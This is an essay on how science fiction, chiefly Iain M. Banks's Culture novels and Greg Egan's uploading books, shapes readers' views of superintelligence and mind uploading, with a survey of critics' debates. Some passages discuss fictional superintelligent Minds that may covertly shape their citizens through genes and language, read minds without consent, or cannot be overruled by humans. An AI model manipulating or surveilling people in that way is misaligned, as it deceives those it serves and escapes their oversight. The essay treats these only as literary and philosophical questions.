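# How science fiction shapes views of which superintelligent and uploaded futures are desirable

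## Superintelligence, uploading and the three things a story can influence

Since the late 1980s, a few science fiction novels have given many readers, including some AI researchers and company founders, their first detailed picture of life alongside superintelligent machines or as a mind inside a computer. The best known are the Culture novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks (1987–2012) and two books by the Australian writer Greg Egan, *Permutation City* (1994) and *Diaspora* (1997). Whether such books change what people want from advanced technology, or what they expect of it, is a question about readers, separate from whether an invented story can establish anything that should change their minds.

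### The terms

A superintelligence is an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the Culture, Banks's fictional galactic society of humanoids and machines, superintelligences called Minds run the ships and habitats and do most of the planning. The term recently gained a much looser official use in the United States. Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new phrase has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one. A program that sorts tax forms could therefore be called Super Intelligence without being a superintelligence in the older sense.

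Mind uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means copying a person's brain in enough detail that a computer can run the same mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the steps in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Technicians would scan a particular brain at high resolution, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it to automated microscopes. They would use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, add computational models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. If this worked, the person would wake up as software, in a robot body or a virtual world.

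Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a more gradual version in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon measures a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models it, and wires the program in beside it. The patient holds a button that switches between the neurons and the program. Once pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump, continuing until the brain is gone.

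People disagree about whether an upload would be "the same mind" as the original. On the view Moravec calls "body identity", a person is a particular body, and the upload is a deluded impostor. Moravec defends "pattern identity", the view that a person is the process going on in the head and body, so whatever preserves the process preserves the person. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* acknowledges that transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human capacities, do not all agree with him.

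A mass upload is a future in which most people live as uploaded minds. *Diaspora* is set in one, where only a minority of far-future humanity still prefers flesh, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg*. A posthuman society is one whose members have abilities or bodies far beyond those of present humans, like Moravec's uploads, who think a thousand times faster than before and swap memories. Post-scarcity is a condition in which people can satisfy nearly all their material wants without work or payment. Citizens of the Culture, for example, have no money, and those who work do so for pleasure. These conditions can occur separately. Most of the Culture's humanoids keep their bodies, and a society of uploads might still charge its members for computer time.

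### Possible, likely, good

Such a novel may give a reader a new opinion about whether a technology is possible, how likely it is to arrive, or whether life with it would be good. These opinions rest on different grounds, which is easy to miss when holding all three at once. Uploading is possible if physics and the workings of the brain allow it, which is a question for neuroscientists and engineers. Whether it is likely also depends on money, rivalry, law and which other inventions come first. Whether it would be good depends on what the life would be like and what a person values, and the answer might differ between those who upload and those who stay behind.

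In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) does rather well at separating three questions: whether the Singularity is possible, whether it is likely, and whether it would be good. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician as well as a novelist, and the Singularity is his name for the point at which minds greater than human take over technological progress and old models of the future stop working. On whether it is possible, he reports real doubts, including some philosophical arguments against thinking machines and a minority guess that the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. He argues that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a government which forbids it merely hands it to someone else. He states this argument openly, so readers can dispute it. On whether the result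 would be good, he says it could be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities.

*Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993), which the novelist Frederik Pohl wrote with Moravec for the magazine *Omni*, makes "you" the patient. Micromanipulators slide a comb with some hundred thousand tines, each carrying a hundred thousand connections, into the bundle of fibres that joins the halves of your brain. The operation takes about eight hours. You wake without even a headache, and a grinning doctor welcomes you to immortality. Pohl and Moravec then concede that this is science fiction "today", but remark that nuclear power, spaceships, television and robots once were too.

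A reader who has just enjoyed waking up immortal is then led to think about television, and the pleasantness of the scene becomes something like a reason to expect it. But the headache is missing only because the story was written that way. The list of science fiction inventions also includes only those that arrived. Matter transmitters were science fiction too, and Moravec himself considered the technical problems of building one well beyond anything foreseeable. Estimating a probability from the comparison would require counting the failures as well.

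People also sometimes respond to worries about whether a future would be good by denying that it will happen. Jim Fehlinger, a contributor to a transhumanist mailing list, recalled in *Remembrance of things transhuman (long)* (1999) that in 1963, as a sixth-grader, he told his class about Arthur C. Clarke's speculations on personal immortality. Some of the children got angry, and the teacher calmed them by assuring everybody that it was nonsense and would never happen.

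A book review that circulated on the same list, under the heading *FYI:psychoceramics*, contains a subtler case. Moravec had mentioned that a few reviewers called his earlier book "horrific" and "immoral". The reviewer found this curious, because the ideas were not terribly strange to a mind steeped in science and science fiction since adolescence. But a familiar idea can still be horrific. Years of reading might affect a person's judgement by making such ideas seem less strange, and the person could easily mistake that familiarity for a considered opinion that the future in question is fine.

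### A society nobody has lived in

Nobody has been governed by a superintelligence or uploaded, so a reader's picture of either can last for decades without any experience to correct it. Readers can eventually check what fiction tells them about more ordinary technologies. Someone who read about the video telephone in a 1950s story could make a video call half a century later and find it useful and slightly tiring.

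Specialists are not much better placed. Vinge writes of the months after the Singularity, "I have only analogies to point to", and his analogy is the rise of humankind. He separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order, and asks whether running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. He thinks many speculations about superintelligence describe only the weak kind. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity online with Vinge, and the first post was about whether posthumans would be understandable at all.

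The characters in a novel have to talk, so a novelist who writes about a superintelligence has to decide what it sounds like and what it cares about. The reader gets a definite answer, whereas the essayists offer an analogy and leave the question open.

All this makes it plausible that fiction has an unusual influence here, but doesn't show that it has any. Readers know that Banks made the Culture up. They also have a little relevant experience, such as being retired, depending on institutions whose workings they can't follow, and now working beside AI systems. And religions described life without a body long before computers existed.

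### How the ideas passed between fiction and research

Scientists as well as novelists developed these ideas. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, was writing about them by 1959. In a passage from that year, quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), Good describes people setting a machine to design a better machine, followed by an "explosion" and an end to the need for work. He left open whether this would lead to a utopia. Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spending many times more to reach that of a baby, and paying a little extra for "the baby Newton". People would then teach the machine its own construction and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. Later writers quote the version in Good (1966), which defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual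 activities of any human. Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He then discussed a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor.

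Vinge and Moravec borrowed from each other. In Vinge's novel *True Names*, an old woman with advanced senility writes programs to replace her failing abilities, hoping to finish before her body dies. Moravec lists this among his methods of transfer, alongside the surgery. His own case rested on hardware. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) estimated that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system where it is most specialised, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. His book *Mind Children*, which he adapted as *After Life* (1989), brought such ideas to a wider public. Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in print in *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, in the essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he cited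 Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years.

In the 1990s much of this conversation moved to a mailing list. Max More and Tom Morrow had started a magazine called *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and many people first encountered transhumanist views on the institute's list, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. Moravec gave the keynote at the institute's first conference, in 1994, and science fiction authors came to later ones, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the think tank the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The forum post *A double feature on the Extropians* names among the prominent members Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote extensively about the dangers of AI.

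Some members saw novels as a way to recruit. In a 1999 thread, one suggested the science fiction community as a place to talk about transhumanism, and another recommended Bruce Sterling's *Holy Fire*. David Blenkinsop (1999), in *Re: Advertising Transhumanism*, replied that he had got bored halfway through and quit reading.

Fehlinger was a more willing reader. He came across the Extropians while searching for discussions of Banks, having already read Vinge, and he read Egan afterwards. In his memoir, he recalls that most of the stories he grew up on had sudden transformations in them, caused by aliens or a mad professor's machine. He never took those for serious forecasts, and assumed that any radical change in humanity lay tens of thousands or even millions of years off. Around 1976 a friend startled him by insisting that it would take a thousand years at most. Vinge's novel *Marooned in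 Realtime* lowered his estimate to a few hundred. In a second message an hour later, *Remembrance of things transhuman (rest)* (1999), he credits *Mind Children* with making the change thinkable within his own lifetime, and an essay by Yudkowsky with arguing that it was only decades away, though he had not quite decided whether he believed it. Only one of these four influences was a novel. Fiction had prepared him to find the subject interesting, but nonfiction did more to change when he thought it might happen.

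The list influenced fiction in turn. The British novelist Charles Stross told AFP that it was among the inspirations for *Accelerando* (2005), in which a character uploads her mind to travel to another star. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More says Stross got all the book's many ideas from years of reading the list. SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* gives more credit to Vinge's Singularity. Novelists and researchers read each other so closely that it is hard to tell whether any one belief came from a book.

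### What different kinds of evidence can show

A careful reader can work out what a novel depicts, what its author merely stipulates and where the author has left room for doubt. This establishes what readers could have absorbed from the novel, but not what they actually did. Critics who know a novel thoroughly can also disagree about whether its society is pleasant.

Testimony like Fehlinger's gets closer to actual readers. At best it shows that a person remembers a book as having mattered, and how. But the people who offer it have chosen to speak, often long after they read the book, and Fehlinger can't know what he would have believed if his local supermarket hadn't stocked Clarke's paperbacks.

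A survey would compare him with hundreds or thousands of other people, many of whom never read science fiction. Researchers could then see whether people who read more of it approve more of uploading, and by how much, after controlling for factors like age and education. But a survey taken at a single moment can't show whether the reading or the approval came first, and someone who already likes the idea of living forever will seek out novels about it.

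Experimenters get round this by giving an upload story to a randomly chosen half of a group and something else to the other half, then comparing their answers. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the story caused the difference. But half an hour with a short text is a poor substitute for reading science fiction throughout adolescence. An effect measured minutes later may be gone in a month, and a null result would not rule out a slow change in views over years.

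Only argument and what is known about brains, computers and people can help show whether the changed opinion is correct. If an experiment found that *Diaspora* left every reader longing to be uploaded, uploading would be no more feasible than before, and no more likely to be worth having. Philosophers have asked what an invented case can support, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all three judgements. A story might teach readers something true about what they value even if its author knows no more than anyone else about what engineers will manage by 2060.

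## The Culture novels: what they show and whether that society is good

Banks published ten Culture books, and people who know them well still disagree about whether the Culture would be a good place to live. Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, found that critics have mostly called the society either a utopia or an empire. They disagree partly because the stories mostly take place at the society's edges, among spies, mercenaries and enemies. The fullest account of ordinary life is Banks's essay *A few notes on The Culture*, which he posted to a science fiction newsgroup in August 1994, according to *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* (2017).

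### How the Culture works

About thirty trillion people live in the Culture. Their ancestors belonged to seven or eight humanoid species, whose ships and space habitats formed a loose federation some nine thousand years earlier. Most people in the Culture live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star as a planet does. Each can hold perhaps 50 billion people on its inner surface and spins roughly once a day, which gives them night and something like Earth's gravity. The Hub at the centre usually houses a Mind, which runs the transport and factories and answers everyone's questions.

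Other Minds run starships, the largest of which carry millions of people. A Mind needs no crew, and Banks describes the status of the humans aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Drones, which are floating robots of roughly human intelligence, have the same rights as humans. In an interview with David Conyers (2011), Banks suggested picturing them as "sarcastic suitcases".

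In this moneyless economy, machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, and the remaining supervision is light enough for people or drones to enjoy. Banks thinks people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and that finding a balance between the two is one of the most important tasks in setting up such a society.

The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them by refusing to talk to an offender or not inviting him to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again. People who crave power mostly play elaborate games, often in virtual reality. If one of them leaves for a less advanced planet, hoping to become its god, the Culture sends someone after him.

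Anyone may call a vote on anything at any time, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote. A Hub or a similar machine then usually carries out the decision. Voters have less say on a ship, where the Mind is in effect the ship itself, though Banks says even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen.

Nearly everyone in the Culture inherits engineered genes. Most humans there can switch off pain, release drugs into their blood from glands in the nervous system (with no hangover or addiction), and change sex over about a year by wanting to. They usually live for 350 to 400 years and look about twenty-five for three centuries of that time. Then they die, because the prevailing view is that death gives shape to life. But nothing is compulsory, and some choose immortality, some transfer their personalities into AIs, and others go into Storage and ask to be woken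 when something really different is happening.

Banks admits that this is partly wish-fulfilment, but he argues that it also shows where a society needs to change. If a society treats one sex better, people will gradually change to that sex until the imbalance becomes obvious and creates pressure for reform. If most people choose to spend most of their time drugged, that is a sign that ordinary life needs improving. The idea is ingenious, but heavy drug use might equally lead a society to develop better drugs instead of improving ordinary life.

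Contact is the small part of the Culture that finds and studies other civilisations and, when it thinks it wise, interferes with them. Within it, Special Circumstances does the spying and killing that everyone else would rather not do. Banks told Roberts (2014) that he invented the Culture to solve a plot problem, because he had a hero who was extremely good at war and needed to put him on the side of the good guys. From the beginning, the Culture had to be able to prove with statistics that its interference generally did more good than harm. Banks described its people as "wishy-washy liberals with fabulous weaponry" (*In conversation with Patrick Ward*).

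He took some of this more seriously as a forecast than the rest. In the 1994 essay he calls the physics behind his starships fake, and concedes that no material may ever be strong enough for an Orbital. But he considered AI probably inevitable if humanity survives. He also argued that states and companies would lose power over people who live in space, because self-sufficient habitats are hard to control and rebels need to win only once. Habitats could presumably leave the Culture for the same reasons, and in his account some do. He was more tentative about the machines' goodwill, writing only that it is "quite possible" they would agree to help the civilisation that made them. The machines in the novels do help, but this is little evidence about real ones, because he chose to write them that way. He later told Conyers that the Culture was more a symbol than a blueprint, and that he had resisted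 explaining how it came about.

### An attractive place with unhappy visitors

In Time's *Iain Banks*, an interviewer asked Banks whether he thought of the Culture as a utopia and whether he would live in it. He replied, "Good grief yes, to both!" In a CNN interview quoted in the blog post *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008), he called it his "secular heaven". He added that it was his personal utopia, and that he hadn't surveyed a cross-section of humanity to find out what theirs would be.

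Many readers like the Culture too, including some leaders of technology companies. Readers don't need new tastes to want to live on its Orbitals, which tend to look like countryside, with the fast transport hidden on the underside. Banks told Conyers that he had considered how people with vast wealth and power have chosen to live throughout history, and concluded that they like plenty of space and an unspoiled view, with the connections of a city.

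The Minds are also likeable and funny. They choose their ships' names, and in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs (2009) lists *Prosthetic Conscience* and *I Blame the Parents* among his favourites. A superintelligence that can joke about its own power is easier to trust, although a tyrant could presumably learn to do this too.

Banks knew that a whole series about happy people would be dull. He told io9 that he used sceptics and enemies as viewpoint characters partly to keep the books from getting preachy. The hero of *Consider Phlebas*, the first novel, is Horza, a shape-changer who thinks the Culture has surrendered its humanity to machines. He fights it for the Idirans, a species of religious conquerors. Banks told Roberts that he had tried hard to make the Culture look like the bad guys, at least at the start, but that he was plainly on its side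 ("La Culture: c'est moi").

In *The Player of Games*, a champion player is so bored with paradise that he cheats to win a game, and ends up playing for Special Circumstances in a cruel empire. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Banks, Iain M*, *Use of Weapons* is about the Culture's guilt over manipulating poorer societies and offers no easy answers.

*Look to Windward* (2000) is the saddest of them. Contact has secretly encouraged reformers among the Chelgrians, a predatory species with a strict caste system, and set off a civil war that killed billions. A Chelgrian soldier whose wife died in the war comes to an Orbital on a mission to destroy its Hub. The Mind there remembers the people it killed in the war against the Idirans, when it destroyed Orbitals that some inhabitants had refused to leave. In the end, the Mind and the soldier choose to die together, after the Mind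 has arranged for a successor.

Banks told Roberts that this civil war was nearly unique and that it horrified the Culture. He said the failure would go into the statistics and make later interventions more cautious. The novel is still a serious criticism of Contact. But the Mind is perhaps the novel's most sympathetic character, and a reader could easily finish the book thinking worse of the Culture's foreign policy and better of superintelligence.

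### Yudkowsky's complaint about the Minds

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) calls Banks "the one to beat" among writers of science fiction utopias and tries to improve on his utopia. The post is part of Fun Theory, a series about what would make a very long and very comfortable life worth living. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to reach people who turn away from transhumanism, or from life itself, because they can't imagine any future in which they would be happy.

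Yudkowsky begins with what the citizens lack. In Fun Theory, he recommends High Challenge (difficulties that fully engage a person) and Complex Novelty (a supply of new things worth learning). The Culture has very complicated games, but nothing lasting depends on them, and its citizens have little reason to be curious about their own futures. They also don't live by their own strength, which is another of his requirements. When they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out for themselves, so they never become more capable. He finds it obvious that they should grow into Minds over time, and suspects that their failure to do so is connected to their choice to die after four hundred years.

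But Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Minds have replaced the humans as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who musters an army, leads it and defeats the White Witch without needing the four human children who are supposed to be the heroes. The Minds don't need the humans either. His objection would remain even if better rules stopped the Minds from meddling in people's lives. He asks readers to imagine that they already had health, a long life and the promise of growing more intelligent. Would they then want anyone to create powerful new superintelligences nearby, or would they rather stay the main characters? If someone answers that the Culture couldn't have its wealth without the Minds, he takes this as an admission that the Minds are a drawback that people accept in exchange for wealth.

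He suggests building a superintelligence that is not a person and has no experiences, at least at first. Existing humans could then grow up at a comfortable pace and decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to create.

The last part of Yudkowsky's argument concerns Contact. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that good works are the Culture's "sole justification" for the easy life its population enjoys. Yudkowsky considers this position unstable. If the life is good enough, it needs no further justification, and if it isn't, somebody should change it. He argues that rescuing people can't give life lasting meaning, because a successful rescuer eventually runs out of people to rescue. The Minds could also do the rescuing faster and better by themselves, so letting humans take part is a kindness to them.

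### How well the complaint holds up

The point about good works is hard to answer. Banks compared the Culture, at its worst, to the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread and sweetmeats to the peasants, though he told Roberts that this was still better than nothing. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the Minds greatly respect a handful of humans who can reliably make the right decision. Fal 'Ngeestra in *Consider Phlebas* is one of them, and the Culture consults her about problems nobody else can solve. She shows that a human can matter to the Minds, but almost none of the Culture's thirty trillion people have her ability.

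The same commenter argued that people do need the Minds, because ambitious men seeking glory in war have destroyed one civilisation after another, and only something like a Mind could protect everyone from them. Banks's notes give this some support, since in them Contact pursues the would-be god to his backward planet. But the argument establishes only that the Culture needs a guard. If anyone could build Yudkowsky's impersonal superintelligence, it might do the job equally well without also being a person wittier than everyone else. Either kind of guard would have to be trustworthy, because no human could overrule it.

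Zubon, another commenter, raised a more awkward problem. If people can grow into Minds, some will want to do it immediately, and the first to succeed will overshadow everyone else, as the Minds do. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could isolate the people who grew too fast, or slow down their experience of time, so that nobody would have to race to keep up. That might work, but a machine that decides how fast everyone may think would still have a large role in the story, even if it has no personality.

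Some commenters also pointed out that other civilisations in the books outgrow the human condition by Subliming, which means leaving the material universe for a state that Banks describes only vaguely. The Culture could do it too, so its people have apparently chosen to remain as they are. Yudkowsky rejected this defence. He said that Banks had added Subliming later and that it made nonsense of the war in the first novel, in which neither side tried to win by becoming more intelligent. He refused to regard *Excession* (1996) as canon, saying "it never happened". When someone argued that the ancient and powerful Dra'Azon in *Consider Phlebas* fit the description of a Sublimed species, Yudkowsky replied that the term never appears in the book, which he had just reread. It is fair to criticise the early novels on their own, but the criticism then applies only to them.

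Banks told Roberts that the Culture stays behind because it considers Subliming selfish while there is still good to do in the physical universe. His notes contain what may be a better reply to Yudkowsky. People in the Culture went through eras of living largely in cyberspace and eras of altering their bodies beyond recognition, but by the time of the novels they have returned to something more classical. Banks told Conyers that humans would try everything and then mostly go back to being recognisably human, because purpose-built machines would always be better at the rest. On this account nobody has stunted the Culture's people, but Banks is guessing what people would do after trying such things, and Yudkowsky could reasonably guess differently.

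Another question is why anyone should bother to do something that a Mind could do better. In *Look to Windward* the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write music as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, quite easily, but it doesn't think this diminishes his achievement, any more than flying to the top of a mountain diminishes the achievement of those who climb it. Chess players have been in a similar position for decades and still seem to enjoy the game. A doctor whose patients would do better without her has a different problem, because she wanted to be useful as well as to practise a difficult skill.

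One commenter didn't expect to be the main character anyway, so didn't see why it mattered. Most people could say the same about the present world, where a few politicians and inventors make the decisions that get into history books. Yudkowsky could reply that these people are at least human, and that anyone might in principle join them. That probably comforts some people much more than others.

### Why the Culture might win anyway

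The philosopher Joseph Heath's *Why the Culture Wins* is mainly about whether a society like the Culture would prevail, and less about whether it would deserve to. Heath starts by observing that cultures have usually served a practical function. A society under constant threat of attack celebrates martial virtues, and one with strict factory hours prizes punctuality. Roman culture spread largely because it sustained a large and durable empire. But nearly every country now accepts the need for markets and a bureaucratic state, and these seem to work about equally well with American, Japanese or European habits. Cultures therefore increasingly compete on how catchy they are. Heath borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, a piece of culture that people copy from one another. A chain letter, for example, can spread widely without benefiting anyone.

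Heath then supposes that technology has solved all the remaining problems of production and order, as slap-drones solve crime. Cultures would no longer need to be useful, and the one that humanoids found hardest to resist would win. The friend who introduced him to the novels compared the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand. She said that dogs of any breed released there all revert to the same kind of dog within a couple of generations.

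In Heath's account, the Culture reproduces through Contact, which helps the good guys win, meaning those who share the Culture's values, including its belief in the rights of machines. The Culture's people need this work because unlimited choice has left them with no basis for choosing. Heath argues that hobbies can't give a life meaning, since anyone could give one up and it would make no difference, but that bringing freedom to others can. This explains why such easygoing people never surrender in a war with 851.4 billion casualties, and why Horza prefers the Idirans, whose actions at least have some seriousness. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet, except that Banks gets the reader to sympathise with the Culture.

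Heath shows clearly how a society could be likely to spread without being good. As a prediction, though, his argument leaves out birth rates. One reader replied that a group like the Amish, whose many children keep to its ways, would eventually outnumber everyone else, however seductive other ways of life might be. People in the Culture conventionally have one child each. Another reader answered that the children might revert to Culture norms, in which case large families would make little difference.

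The novels partly support Heath. In *Use of Weapons* the politician Beychae warns that the Culture wants other people to be like it and believes machines should run every civilisation. But in Banks's notes, Contact tries not to turn others into miniature versions of the Culture, and the Culture generally doesn't encourage immigration, which would be strange if it existed only to copy itself. Banks told Conyers that Contact discovered Earth in 1977 and has so far left it alone as part of a control group. Part of the Culture also broke away rather than fight the Idirans. Norman denies that the Culture is an empire, arguing that it constantly examines itself to avoid becoming one. Heath might answer that missionaries always believe they are doing the right thing, and he does count such self-deception as part of what makes the Culture so effective. But if both restraint and interference count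 as evidence for his theory, it is hard to see what could count against it.

His argument about meaning also depends on treating everything optional as a hobby. Friendship and having children are optional, but they aren't hobbies. A Culture citizen could give up mountaineering without much consequence, but giving up her friends would affect them too.

### What scarcity leaves behind

Jacobs reads the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale, and he doubts that it has got rid of scarcity. His best example is the premiere of Ziller's new piece in *Look to Windward*. Anyone on the Orbital can experience the concert in a perfect simulation, but people want to be in the stadium, which has limited seats. So they begin to trade favours for tickets, such as inviting people they can't stand to dinner or agreeing to go camping. The Hub is delighted that they have reinvented money. Similarly,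 the hero of *The Player of Games* wants to win, which requires someone else to lose, and he wants a woman who isn't interested in him.

This fairly corrects the idea that post-scarcity means getting everything one wants. But it is a weak objection to living in the Culture, since people on Earth also experience unrequited love and face material scarcity as well.

Jacobs's second criticism is more serious. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a perfect city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a closet, and Jacobs thinks Special Circumstances is Banks's version of that closet. At the end of *Look to Windward*, for example, a Culture weapon tortures a Chelgrian conspirator to death and then stays to observe the body. Nobody else is present, so the cruelty can't serve as a warning. Banks was uneasy about Special Circumstances too. In GamesRadar's *From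 The Archives*, he says he would like the Culture to better reflect the principle that one should not do such things, but that Special Circumstances sometimes decides something needs to be done.

The comparison with Omelas is imperfect, because the Culture's comfort doesn't depend materially on anyone's suffering. Banks told Roberts that nobody could go out and find the downtrodden masses who support it. Jacobs has psychological dependence in mind. People in the Culture learn about less fortunate beings as part of their education, and Banks's notes describe regular reminders like this as necessary to prevent "terminal decadence". Jacobs concludes that "Utopia requires enemies", because a society without internal struggles will always have to find external ones.

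Banks's explanation for all the fighting is that he liked writing it. He told io9 that nearly all of the Culture's business is "boringly peaceful", and partly blamed the puppet series *Thunderbirds* for his love of explosions. Jacobs anticipates this reply, accepting that novels need conflict but suggesting that people about whom nobody could tell a story would not be recognisable as people. That seems too strong. Banks also told io9 that, with different talents and interests, he could have written about anguished relationships on an Orbital. He thought he and his readers would find the result boring, but novelists have long written books of that kind about recognisable people.

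### Reading the Culture as a dystopia

Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) deliberately reads the novels against their author's intent. It accepts broad claims about the Culture only if events in the books confirm them, and treats the rest as the society's flattering account of itself. Read this way, the citizens look suspiciously alike. The hero of *The Player of Games* is considered a rare misfit, yet he shares nearly all of the Culture's values and would hardly stand out on Earth. When Special Circumstances wants someone really ruthless, it has to hire an outsider. Any citizen could raise an army of clones, but none does. Boris the Brave concludes that the Minds must control the population, probably through its genes, though possibly through very subtle propaganda.

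Boris the Brave is equally suspicious of the Minds. Other superintelligences in the novels have quite different values, so intelligence alone can't explain the Minds' kindness. A few Minds go rogue, and the others destroy them. Boris the Brave infers that the founding Minds locked in their own values and that their successors keep order by monitoring and force, with the humans as pampered pets. The human agents of Special Circumstances are there for show, since a Mind could build an avatar to do the job better.

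Some of this is plainly in the books. Everyone in the Culture has a terminal, a device for talking to the Minds, and the hero of *The Player of Games* explains that this makes it hard to get away with anything. Jacobs notes that people can tell the Minds to stop listening and that the Minds apparently obey. In *Excession*, a ship reads people's minds without permission. The other ships shun it and give it an obscene nickname, but they don't stop it.

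The best evidence of manipulation is Marain, the language that the Minds designed for the Culture. A drone notices the hero's personality changing when he mostly speaks the cruel empire's language instead. Banks told Roberts that Marain encourages people to think rationally and humanely, so it isn't really culturally neutral. In The Courier's *Author Iain M Banks on latest Culture novel Surface Detail*, Banks compares the machines to capricious Greek gods who enjoy playing with human lives.

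But the case for secret control of the population rests largely on things that the novels don't mention, and the novels follow only a tiny number of citizens out of many trillions. They may lack a clone army because Banks didn't think of one or had no use for it. Boris the Brave decides in advance to ignore such explanations and treat the novels as descriptions of a real place. This is an enjoyable way to read, but every gap in the story then needs a cause inside the story, and an all-powerful manipulator can explain any gap.

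The Culture's refusal to Sublime, for instance, becomes a sign that its citizens are trapped in stasis. But in his last interview, quoted in Gizmodo's *Iain M. Banks explains why the Culture will never end*, Banks gave a simpler reason for keeping the Culture around. He said that the decision was deliberate and that finishing off the series would have been too easy.

In his notes, he also contradicts the picture of a uniform population. He mentions megalomaniacs, murderers, and people who leave for societies they like better, though Contact monitors those who leave. But he also confirms that nearly everyone has altered genes and that AIs design new AIs to want certain things. If we trust the notes, the population is more varied than Boris the Brave describes, but somebody has still designed it to a considerable extent.

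### What rereading could and could not settle

Careful rereading could settle some of these disputes, such as whether Contact tries to turn other societies into copies of the Culture or how freely people can leave, but the critics would first have to agree on what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky excludes *Excession*, Boris the Brave discounts what the Culture's people say about themselves, and Banks's essay contains much that his characters never mention.

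Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted all of Banks's account. Yudkowsky would still dislike being outclassed by the Minds, however kind they were. In the comments on his post, Robin Hanson asked what the point was of hearing his "wish lists" when he didn't engage with moral philosophy. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't clear what an argument about ultimate values would consist of beyond sharing the mental images that bring out a person's preferences. If he is right, the comparison with Narnia is most of the argument, and a reader who never objected to Aslan has little to refute. The disagreement about death is similar. Banks's characters think it bad manners to pretend that death isn't natural, while Yudkowsky can't understand why anyone in perfect health would choose it at four hundred.

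The dispute about manipulation is partly of this kind too. Suppose the Minds did shape people's genes and language to make them grow up tolerant and content. Some readers will say such people have never really chosen anything, while others will say all parents try to do this and the Minds are merely better at it.

Heath and Banks also disagree about psychology. Heath expects people with unlimited choice to lose their sense of who they are, whereas Banks expects them to have a wonderful time as long as they can feel useful. Either might be right about some people, and a novelist can make either prediction come true for every character.

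## Novels about uploaded life: Permutation City, Diaspora and darker stories

Moving a mind into a machine is a minor convenience in most of the Culture novels, but it is Egan's main subject in *Permutation City* and *Diaspora*. He works out what uploaded people would do all day, who would run their computers and what might kill them. *Diaspora*, the later book, is much happier. Other writers have since used uploading to horrify readers. Nobody has uploaded a person, so all these writers were free to decide what it would be like. Even Asimov Press' hopeful *Building Brains on a Computer* says that scaling present methods up to a human brain may be a challenge.

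### Waking up as a Copy

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) begins with Paul Durham waking in a sunny bedroom in Sydney in June 2045. He feels wonderful for a minute or so, then remembers that he went to a clinic to have his brain scanned, and realises that he is the scan. He is a Copy, Egan's word for an uploaded person, and the flesh-and-blood Durham is outside, living in his flat and sleeping with his girlfriend.

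The computer saves computation wherever the Copy won't notice. It traces light backwards from his simulated retinas, so it computes in detail only what he is looking at. It models his body down to structures smaller than a cell, but fakes the taste of muesli with rules of thumb. Coffee does wake him up, because the model includes the caffeine receptors the scan found on his neurons. The pedestrians in the street are recordings, as hard as steel, and a frail old woman carries him on her back for a while without noticing.

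Even with these shortcuts and a cluster of more than a billion processors, the Copy thinks seventeen times more slowly than his original. The original's voice reaches him as a squeak until a program slows it down. Anyone who wants to spend an afternoon with an uploaded great-grandfather must slow down to match him, which takes half a week of real time, so most relatives send videos instead.

Even the richest Copies run seventeen times slower than living people. They have trusts and computers of their own, while poorer Copies buy time on a world market, run more slowly still, and stop altogether when the price of computing rises too far, until it falls again. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) takes from this an "economics of ontology", meaning that a Copy's bank balance determines whether and how fast it exists. Rich Copies also worry that a government could turn against them or that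 a large public project could buy up the world's processors. Durham later uses this fear to sell them places in a refuge that he says nobody can ever switch off.

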